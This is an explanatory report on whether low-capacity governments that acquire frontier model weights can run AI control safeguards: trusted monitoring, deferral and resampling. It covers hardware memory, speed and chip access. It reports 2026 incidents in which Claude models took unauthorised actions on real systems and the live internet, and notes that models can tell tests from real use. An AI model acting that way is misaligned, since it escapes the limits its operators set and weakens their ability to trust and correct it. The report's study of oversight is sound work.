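# Trusted Monitor Models and Spare Computing Power in Low-Capacity States That Run Frontier AI

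## What a trusted monitor is, and how a state could come to need one

A trusted monitor is an AI model that checks the work of a more capable model for an operator who is unsure what that model will do. Large AI developers have the staff to vet such a monitor and the chips to run it. A government that obtains a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current AI capability) may have neither.

A ministry might have a copy of a frontier model, one server and a handful of engineers, none of whom helped train the model. No institute in the country tests AI systems. The minister wants the model to write code for the tax office, summarise diplomatic cables and manage part of the government network. The engineers may be able to start the model and give it work. Monitoring it is harder, and some methods also require a weaker model that the engineers have reason to trust and computing power beyond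 what the main work uses.

### Weights, tokens and inference

The ministry has a very large file of numbers on its disks. These numbers are the weights of a language model, which is a neural network, or web of connected processing units. Each weight is the strength of one connection. Training software adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples, and the final values encode what the model has learned to do. Running the trained network is called inference. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, with about four tokens to every three English words. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires computation.

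Training costs far more than inference, which is why a state might want weights that somebody else has trained. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to the report, anyone who holds the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use them, and an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The low price per token means little to a ministry without suitable hardware. These figures describe models that are now old, but the gap has not closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at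 hundreds of millions of dollars.

A copy of the weights is only part of a finished product. In the survey's terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface and other components. Many such systems include filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. A thief gets the model but not the filters, the usage logs or the people who read the logs. Writers on security usually treat this as a danger to everyone else, because the new holder can use the model without restrictions. But the new holder also loses whatever protection the developer had against the model's own faults, and has to rebuild it.

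### Why an operator would want an outside check

The most important fault here is misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a model towards an imperfect substitute for their intended goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Nobody can yet detect misalignment with confidence by examining a model's weights. Methods for interpreting a model's internal computations exist, but few developers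 use them, and they have not proved competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

Using evidence published before December 2025, the survey concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. Events in 2026 have made that conclusion less certain. On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, and that in the three earlier incidents a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of any hidden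 hostile aim, but they show that a capable model can take unauthorised actions on real systems even while specialists are running it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The harm a misaligned model could do depends on where it works. The survey singles out the importance of the systems around the model, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions its operator permits. The ministry's plan is risky on all three counts, because tax records and government networks are critical systems and a model needs broad access and permissions to administer a network. The survey also warns that organisations deploying AI may come under pressure to invest less in safeguards that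 are costly or slow to develop, and almost any safeguard is costly for an organisation with one server.

Questioning the model would not show whether it can be trusted, because a misaligned model could give the same reassuring answers as an aligned one. A week of trials would not be enough either, given the growing experimental evidence that some models can tell a test from real use. The engineers could review the model's actions themselves, but software can act faster than a few people can read, and reviewers tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. They could also confine the model to a sealed environment, or sandbox, which protects well until the job requires the model to act outside it, as network administration does.

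These limits are the main argument for automated checking by something other than the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the use of AI systems to oversee other AI systems among current lines of research. It describes "AI control", the wider field of managing models that may be misaligned, as nascent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own organisations, and that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. If the best-staffed companies have this difficulty, a handful of engineers will have more of it.

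### Three safeguards and what each one uses

The capable model that does the ministry's main work is called untrusted because the operator cannot rule out that it pursues aims the operator does not want. A trusted model is a weaker model that the operator has evidence will not work against them, and finding that evidence is a large task.

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews what an untrusted model does so that a person or a program can stop a suspicious step. The ministry needs both a trusted model and the computing power to run it on the material under review.

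Deferral means having the trusted model do a doubtful step instead of the untrusted one. The trusted model must then be good enough to do the step, which is different from being good enough to judge it. Deferral may add little computation, because the smaller model does the work in place of the larger one, but the hardware must still have room for both.

Resampling means having the untrusted model produce a step more than once before anyone carries it out, so that an odd version can stand out from the rest. It can work without a trusted model if a person or a simple program compares the versions. But it needs spare inference compute, meaning capacity left over after the main work or taken away from it, and it uses that capacity to run the ministry's most demanding model.

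A ministry with a trusted model but little spare computing power might still hand a few sensitive steps to that model, and one with spare computing power but no trusted model might resample the frontier model's outputs. The problem is harder for a ministry that has neither.

### What makes a state operator low-capacity

A low-capacity state operator is a government body that runs an advanced model with little suitable hardware, few specialists and no established evaluation institute. The definition does not consider national wealth, military strength or skill at espionage. A state can be good at breaking into foreign networks and still lack accelerators (the specialised chips that run large models) and people who know how to evaluate a model.

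North Korea illustrates how a state could be much better at obtaining other people's files than at running a frontier model safely. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. The figure comes from a 2015 BBC report based on a defector's warnings, so it deserves caution. Even if it is right, it measures only the first ability.

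Evaluation institutes are easy to overlook when planning for hardware, and money alone does not produce one quickly. Britain, Japan and South Korea each have a government-backed AI safety or security institute, and staff of all three contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Engineers in those countries can turn to their institute for a second opinion on a model. Without such an institute, the ministry's engineers would have to judge the frontier model and any candidate monitor themselves, or rely on a foreign body whose interests may differ from theirs.

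### Theft, and how well developers guard against it

Acquired weights are those that the operator did not train. They can come from theft, transfer from another state or open release. Researchers have studied theft the most. In 2024, RAND published work that drew on interviews with specialists from government, industry and AI companies and identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to reach its weights. Besides hacking, these include bribery, extortion and placing job candidates. RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 also has the measures of levels 1 and 2 in place.

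| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professionals; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
| 3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and by insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
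| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest |

RAND judged level 5 out of reach at the time. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The scheme is still in use, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it to protect research know-how.

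On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta also notes that Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. That admission partly supports the broader claim of weak security, but the exact rating rests on unnamed sources. Rosen expects the remedies, such as isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access,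 to slow model development, which gives the companies a reason to delay adopting them.

For a low-capacity state, the boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most, because RAND places many intelligence agencies just above it. A government with a capable agency, or with one well-placed recruit inside a developer, might obtain weights that it could never have trained. But frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to detect or prevent.

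No theft of frontier weights by a low-capacity state appears to be publicly known. The December assessment concerned the companies' resilience, as the Greek business site newmoney stresses in its account of the *Financial Times* story, and did not find that anyone had stolen a model. RAND did count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and it presents neither as a state operation. The lack of public reports is only modestly reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public.

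A government that used a model through unauthorised access would lose it as soon as the developer noticed, whereas a government that had the model's weights could keep it for good. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of unauthorised access. A few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off the access after a tip in April 2026, and nobody took any weights.

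### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory accusing China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. The same month, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

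RAND's scheme covers both distillation and theft, since a developer can lose its advantage through either. The two differ greatly for a low-capacity state. A state that steals a model's weights only needs to run them, whereas distillation requires training a new model, which takes chips and specialists that a low-capacity state by definition lacks. Such a state is more likely to get a distilled model by downloading one that a better-equipped company has trained on the outputs of another company's model and then published.

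### Transfer and open release

There is little public evidence about one state transferring a model to another. The nearest familiar arrangement is commercial. RAND's list of settings that need protection includes "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs a developer's model independently. A patron state could similarly give an ally a model's weights, and might send engineers and a monitor with them. The ally would then be trusting its patron's judgement, and perhaps its patron's intentions, instead of relying on its own evidence.

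Open release is the easiest route for the recipient. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, often without the training code or data, and cannot recall them afterwards. Casper and Mindermann put such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A ministry willing to accept that delay can obtain a model without spies or a patron if it has a good enough internet connection to download the model and a large enough computer to run it.

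## The hardware a frontier model takes up before a monitor is added

A ministry that has a copy of a frontier model still needs a machine that can run it, and memory is usually the first obstacle. The weights have to fit in memory that the chip can read quickly, whereas a slow chip only makes the model run slowly. Any monitor has to run in the memory left over.

Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so this section uses two large open Chinese models from 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, as substitutes. A stolen closed model could need more hardware than either of them, or less.

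### Weights, cache and overhead

An accelerator has its own fast memory next to the processor. When a model runs, this memory normally holds three kinds of data. The largest is the weights, whose size is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. Moonshot publishes most of them at four bits, so the checkpoint (the set of files that holds the weights) is about 1.56 TB.

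Both models are mixtures of experts. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. In the older "dense" design, every token passes through every parameter. In Kimi K3, 92 of the 93 layers contain 896 experts each, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. Each of these layers also has two experts that process every token. Producing a token uses only about 104 billion parameters, less than 4 per cent of the total, so it takes as much computation as it would in a far smaller model.

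Kimi K3 uses only some of its experts for each token, but all of them have to stay loaded in memory. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains in a guide to running the model that this is because the next token may go to different experts. The experts that the router chooses among account for 1,446 GB of the 1,561 GB checkpoint.

The model's working cache also takes up memory. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every word it writes. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation needs its own. Designers have shrunk it considerably. In Kimi K3, 69 layers keep a record of fixed size, and only the other 24 store something for every token. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs a tenth of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide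 from the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running large models.

Overhead takes up the rest of the memory, including scratch space for calculations, buffers for data that accelerators send one another, and gaps left when the software allocates memory. The amount depends on the software as much as on the model, so engineers usually have to measure it on their own machines.

### Kimi K3

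AMD worked through the sum for a server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which share the weights between them. Converted to decimal gigabytes, its figures for each accelerator are:

| Use of memory | GB per accelerator |
|---|---|
| Weights | 205.1 |
| Cache for one text of about a million tokens | 14.5 |
| Other temporary data for that text | 1.0 |
| Left for overhead and other users | 88.7 |
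| Total | 309.2 |

Each accelerator holds more than an eighth of the checkpoint (195 GB) because AMD's software copies some weights onto all of them. The cache figure assumes one byte per stored value and would double to 29 GB with 16-bit values. AMD's printed formula uses two bytes, but its result matches one byte, as does the 8-bit cache described in its text.

In this arrangement every accelerator keeps a full copy of the cache, so eight of them can hold no more text than one, even though 88.7 GB on each adds up to about 710 GB. The 88.7 GB would fit at most six more texts of a million tokens, and overhead would reduce that number. AMD's test used texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, so the million-token case is calculated rather than tested.

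The margin also looks thin on Nvidia hardware. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*, the model "can barely fit" in one server with eight B300s, and an operator with B200s, which have less memory, needs at least 16. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lists a minimum of eight GB300s, which combine the B300 with an Nvidia processor, or eight MI355X or MI350X accelerators. It recommends several servers for "real production traffic".

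Older accelerators can also run Kimi K3, but it takes more of them and more engineering work. In a report posted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one user describes running it on 16 H200s, Nvidia accelerators with 141 GB of memory each. The user first tried a program called vLLM, which loaded 130 GB of weights onto each accelerator instead of the expected 98 GB and left too little room for the cache. Doubling the number of accelerators to 32 barely changed the amount loaded onto each. Another program, SGLang, loaded 103 GB per accelerator and left 8 GB for the cache, enough for about 309,000 tokens shared among all users.

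The fault in the first program had wasted about 440 GB of memory across the 16 accelerators, more than many smaller models occupy. This is one person's account, but it shows that one skilled engineer with public instructions can get such a model running. A less skilled engineer might not notice a problem. According to vLLM, one wrong setting on AMD hardware can corrupt the model's output without producing an error message.

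### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is easier to fit. DeepSeek (2026) released it in April under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. The current version takes up about 893 GB on disk. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so about 235 GB, or 29 GB per accelerator, remains before cache and overhead.

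Less memory than that is actually free. vLLM's standard command leaves 5 per cent of the memory, some 56 GB, outside the program's budget. In the set-up vLLM recommends for H200s, each accelerator also holds its own copy of the model's non-expert parts. The guide limits the context to 800,000 tokens to leave room for the cache, although the model can handle a million. A vLLM note on another Nvidia system gives the checkpoint's size as about 960 GB. If that figure is right, only 168 GB remains before cache and overhead are counted.

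The current version replaced an April preview with the same basic structure. It scores 62.7 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 12.8 for the preview. Its checkpoint is only 28 GB larger, all of it from an add-on that speeds up text generation, so a state that could run the preview can probably run the current version on the same server. The model doing the ministry's main work can therefore become much more capable while leaving almost as much room for a monitor.

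### The same models on Huawei hardware

For states that can buy only Chinese hardware, Huawei's Ascend accelerators are an obvious choice. vLLM-Ascend, a version of vLLM for these chips, has published set-ups for both models. The set-up in *Kimi-K3* runs a version of the model with about 1.49 TB of weights on four Atlas 800 A3 servers. The one in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* requires at least two A3 servers or four of the older A2 servers.

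| Model | Huawei servers | Total accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, four-bit weights | Four A3 (reference set-up) | 4,096 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, compressed | Two A3 or four A2 (minimum) | 2,048 GB |

By size alone, Kimi K3's weights could fit on two A3 servers with about 560 GB to spare. The guide uses four servers but does not call that a minimum. It warns against using the size of the weights to estimate the memory needed at run time. Even the four-server set-up limits each text to about 133,000 tokens.

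The minimum Huawei setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro has nearly twice the memory of eight H200s. It also splits the model across at least two machines, which engineers have to connect and keep on matching software. A ministry with a single A3 server would have to run a smaller model. vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi K2.6* describes a compressed version of an earlier Moonshot model that fits on one A3 server.

### Speed on full hardware

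How much work the model can do depends on more than whether it fits into memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests accelerators on coding tasks like those AI agents carry out. Its results from August 2026 show that when more users share an accelerator, it processes more text in total but answers each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives the figures for B300s, and its *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives those for AMD's chip.

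| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | B300: total tokens per second, per accelerator | MI355X: total tokens per second, per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | 2,648 |
| 50 | 6,083 | 1,622 |
| 100 | 4,051 | No result |
| 200 | 2,027 | No result |

In SemiAnalysis's tests, the B300 processes almost four times as much as the MI355X at 50 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis repeats the tests as the software changes, so the gap may not last.

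These totals probably count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. SemiAnalysis gives its prices per million "total tokens", and dividing the hourly rent of a B300 ($2.26) by its hourly throughput gives the listed price of 10 cents, so the throughput must use the same unit. If the model wrote all 6,083 tokens, each accelerator would be serving about 120 users at 50 tokens per second. But one group of set-ups that vLLM lists for the same benchmark, on 16 GB200s, handles at most 56 requests at once.

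Agents read much more text than they write. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov of the internet company Cloudflare, explains that an agent starts with long instructions and descriptions of its tools. Each new request then contains everything that came before. Reading also makes better use of the hardware. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, so reading speed is usually limited by how fast the accelerator can calculate. The model has to write one token at a time, and the accelerator must fetch the active weights from memory again for each one, so writing speed depends mainly on how fast the memory is.

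Serving a single user produces much less output than the hardware can deliver in total. In vLLM's tests, Kimi K3 wrote 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 GB300s, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for the large model to check. The 16 H200s in the Hugging Face report produced 16.8 tokens per second for one request, but about 147 in total when 54 requests ran together. A ministry with few users could therefore have a server whose memory is full while much of its processing power is idle.

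### Stronger compression

An operator without eight large accelerators can try to compress the model by quantisation, which rounds each parameter's value so that it takes fewer bits to store. A model published at 16 bits per parameter can be compressed a lot this way, but Moonshot has already reduced Kimi K3 to about four bits, so compressing it further requires even coarser rounding.

Hobbyists have made smaller versions of Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes one that averages less than three bits per parameter and takes up 865 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber uses second-gen Optane memory sticks* reports that the smallest community-made version still needs at least 610 GB of memory.

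These sizes could matter more to a state than to a hobbyist. An 865 GB model would in principle fit on eight H200s, half as many as the published checkpoint needed in the Hugging Face report. It is less clear whether the model would still be worth running, because coarser rounding can make a model less accurate and the articles give speeds but no measurements of quality. The ministry would also be running a version whose behaviour Moonshot may never have tested.

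### Weights in ordinary memory or on storage

The other cheap option is to keep most of the weights outside the accelerator, in ordinary computer memory or on solid-state drives. The mixture-of-experts design makes this practical because each token uses only a few experts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes hobbyists who load those experts from a drive for each token. One reported running Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on a laptop with 96 GB of memory.

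A machine can write tokens only as fast as it can read the model's active parameters. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters take up about 55 GB in the published format, so the machine has to read at least that much for every token. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* does this calculation for a $30,000 computer from the American company Tiny Corp that stores the model on 16 solid-state drives. The drives can deliver a combined 238 GB per second, enough for about four tokens per second. By comparison, eight MI355Xs can read from their own memory at 64,000 GB per second.

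Tiny Corp claims 40 tokens per second, but nobody outside the company had tested this at the time of TechRadar's report. To reach that speed with the published weights, the graphics cards would already have to hold nearly everything each token needs, yet they have room for only 8 per cent of the model. Stronger compression or a helper model that drafts text might help. Until someone outside the company measures the machine's speed, four tokens per second is a safer planning figure than 40.

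Hobbyists' results are in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* reports that a hobbyist ran Kimi K2.5 at about four tokens per second on a workstation with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card with only 12 GB of memory. Most of the model sat in 768 GB of second-hand Optane, a type of memory that Intel no longer makes. The copy was heavily compressed, and Kimi K2.5 is a smaller model than Kimi K3. NVIDIA gives its active parameters as 32.86 billion, less than a third of Kimi K3's.

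Another hobbyist ran Kimi K3 itself on a newer generation of Optane. Without a graphics card, a version compressed to one bit per parameter ran at 0.85 tokens per second. The hobbyist then added two RTX 3090 cards and used the 865 GB version, which reached 2.2 tokens per second. Moving almost half the weights from Optane into faster ordinary memory raised the speed to 3.11 tokens per second. The Optane modules ran so hot that the hobbyist considered extra fans essential. A ministry could not order more of these modules from Intel.

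Linking several desktop computers may work better. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* describes running Kimi K2.5 across four machines with 128 GB of memory each. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a test by the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling in which four Apple desktops with a combined 1.5 TB of memory ran a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at about 28 tokens per second. That figure is second-hand, but it suggests a model one generation behind could run at a usable speed on a modest budget. Kimi K3's published checkpoint is slightly too large for those four machines.

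### Agent work at a few tokens per second

Four tokens per second is about three words, which is tolerable for someone reading a short answer on a screen. Agent work involves far more text, because the model writes out its reasoning, issues commands, reads the results and tries again. A commenter quoted by Tom's Hardware took 50,000 tokens as the size of a task and estimated that it would last 13 hours at about one token per second. The same amount of writing would take the following times at the speeds reported above, with one request running at a time:

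| Hardware | Model | Tokens written per second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s with a helper model | Kimi K3 | 370 | 2 minutes |
| 16 GB300s | Kimi K3 | 118 | 7 minutes |
| 16 H200s | Kimi K3 | 16.8 | 50 minutes |
| One RTX 3060 and Optane | Kimi K2.5, compressed | 4 | 3.5 hours |
| Two RTX 3090s, ordinary memory and Optane | Kimi K3, compressed | 3.11 | 4.5 hours |
| Optane, no graphics card | Kimi K3, compressed to one bit | 0.85 | 16 hours |

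Reading adds to these times. The machine with two RTX 3090s read its instructions at 16.8 tokens per second. Suppose the ministry's agent takes 50 steps to repair a program for the tax office, reading 2,000 new tokens and writing 1,000 at each step. If the builder's speeds held for long texts, the reading would take about 1 hour 40 minutes and the writing four and a half hours.

That assumes the machine keeps its working cache between steps. If it discarded the cache, perhaps to make room for another user, it would have to reread the whole history at every step. In total it would read almost 3.8 million tokens, which would take more than two and a half days.

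Some of the minister's plans could still work at such speeds. At four tokens per second, a machine running continuously writes about 346,000 tokens a day, or some 260,000 words, so it could summarise a fair number of diplomatic cables overnight. But it would be too slow to manage a network, where a fault or an intrusion needs a response in less than six hours. If the engineers found the agent's repair to the tax program suspicious and wanted a second version to compare it with, they would have to wait until the next day.

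## How much of that hardware low-capacity states can reach

A ministry can buy accelerators lawfully, get them from a Chinese supplier, smuggle them or rent time on someone else's. Global statistics suggest that the poorest countries have hardly any computing capacity from any of these sources, but the statistics describe large data centres and could miss a single server, which is enough to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro.

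### How computing capacity is distributed

*Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 digital report, measures the capacity of co-location data centres, where companies rent space and power for their own servers. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of this capacity, counted in megawatts. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Supercomputers are even more unevenly spread. Middle-income countries other than China and India produce 15 per cent of the world's economic output but have 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers.

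Neither measure counts AI accelerators. A megawatt of co-location capacity could power web servers or a frontier model, and the figures leave out ministries' own server rooms. The World Bank calls its findings "just indicative". Companies guard their inventories, some governments treat the subject as a security matter, and countries have no common standard for reporting.

Researchers at Oxford University found data centres specialised for AI in 32 countries, while more than 150 countries had none, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025). American companies ran 87 large AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. TechRepublic does not define "hub". The breakdown is by company, so a server that a government bought for its own use would probably not appear in it.

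Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, built a list of 9,946 data centres from public web pages. They found direct evidence of AI use at 181 sites and trained a statistical model to pick out similar ones by features such as power supply, cooling and equipment density. The AI-oriented sites had a combined capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. If companies carry out their published plans, ten countries will have 93 per cent of the capacity in 2030. They label sites without public evidence of AI use "unresolved" rather than assume they have none.

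Studies can disagree even about a rich and open country such as South Korea. Xie and colleagues group it with the United States and China as the core of AI electricity use in 2024, while *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists it among the American allies with no major publicly known cluster of AI chips. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Xie and colleagues also include mixed-use sites that resemble known AI facilities. Given this disagreement, an estimate for Eritrea would deserve little weight.

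### Why the totals miss a single server

A server with eight accelerators is too small to show up in any of these figures, and even the capacity of ten such servers would round to zero. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in Texas was running 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, with a little over 200 megawatts of computing capacity. That is about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. At the same rate, eight accelerators would draw 16 kilowatts, or roughly a millionth of the capacity that Xie and colleagues identified.

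More detailed lists do not help much. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* tracks 75 large sites with satellite images and construction timelines, but only in North America, Europe and Asia. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of company clusters, and warns against treating a cloud region, which is a provider's local group of data centres, as a large accelerator cluster. A country with a cloud region may therefore have few accelerators, while government offices may hold a few even in countries that no list covers.

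There appears to be no reliable public inventory of the accelerators that governments hold in North Korea, Iran or most poor countries. The available evidence comes from trade rules, purchase records and a few reported cases.

### Lawful purchase

American rules apply to most buyers because most accelerators are designed in the United States. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator, at 92 per cent in 2023. The US Commerce Department released a new export rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later.

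Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed one to supply companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, with an exception for companies with American headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for buyers that Washington has approved in advance.

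Besides China, Iran and North Korea, the embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti among them. A tax office in Haiti therefore needs a licence for the same chips as a military laboratory in Iran. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, stated in January that officials would start from a "presumption of denial" when a seller outside the United States wanted to pass certain AI chips on to these countries.

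Poor countries outside these groups can get hardware more easily. The November rule cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licence requirement that Washington never enforced. Kenya is neither under a US arms embargo nor among the five new destinations, so a Kenyan ministry could probably buy an eight-accelerator server without an American licence. The rule also removed a control on exporting AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

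Such a ministry still has to pay for the server and wait for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that computing equipment costs about the same in poor countries as in rich ones. They expect America's largest technology companies, which compete for the same equipment, to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The clearest evidence from Kenya concerns private companies that rent computing power. TechRepublic reports that Qhala, a start-up that develops language models for African languages, has to rent time on distant servers because there are no suitable data centres nearby.

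Low-capacity states face fewer obstacles to getting cheaper hardware. American chip controls cover only the most advanced semiconductors, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. An old consumer card like the RTX 3060 probably falls outside those controls, although wider sanctions on Iran and North Korea also restrict ordinary electronics.

### Chinese suppliers

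TechRepublic reports that African policymakers were negotiating with Huawei in 2025 over adapting existing data centres to Chinese-made chips. It mentions no completed sale.

A state that chooses a Chinese supplier can lose access to American chips. TechRepublic describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia hardware. A small state might face the same choice with much less to offer.

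It is also unclear how many accelerators China has to spare. Chinese institutions still make an effort to buy restricted American chips, which suggests Chinese products do not yet meet all their needs. A poor foreign ministry would compete with those institutions for Huawei's output unless Beijing favoured it. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on Huawei hardware would also take at least two machines.

### Smuggling

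Restricted chips circulate in China, sometimes in small lots. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases recorded in Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026. One state research institute awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s. A second C4ADS study (2026) combines such records with company data and Southeast Asian trade data, and identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users.

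Lots of this size would suit a low-capacity state, which needs only a handful of accelerators and has good reason to avoid a conspicuous shipment. But the A100 is an old chip with at most 80 GB of memory. Two lots of four would provide 640 GB, well short of the 893 GB that DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up, so the buyer would have to find more A100s or newer chips.

*North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (Daily NK, January 2026) reported that North Korean trading companies were bringing in computers and parts, many of them for state bodies. The orders included top-end graphics processors costing tens of thousands of dollars each, mostly for agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. The price suggests data-centre accelerators, since consumer cards cost far less. United Nations sanctions ban the trade, but the companies reportedly smuggle the goods through the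 Chinese border provinces of Liaoning and Jilin with the North Korean government's approval.

The report relies on one unnamed source in China and does not give a chip model or a quantity. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) says only that North Korea is "possibly" acquiring advanced graphics cards illicitly. An older study by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says*, found that sanctions may have hindered North Korea's efforts to secure AI hardware. All three accounts can be true, since a few smuggled accelerators would be enough to fill a server but a small supply for a national programme.

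There is better evidence of actual use, though it concerns smaller models. The South Korean security company Genians spent months studying logs from servers that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used to control its attacks. The group had installed three programs for running open models on its own machines and connected one to a collection of documents. It had also gathered software libraries that let such models use graphics processors. Genians found no sign that the group was training models.

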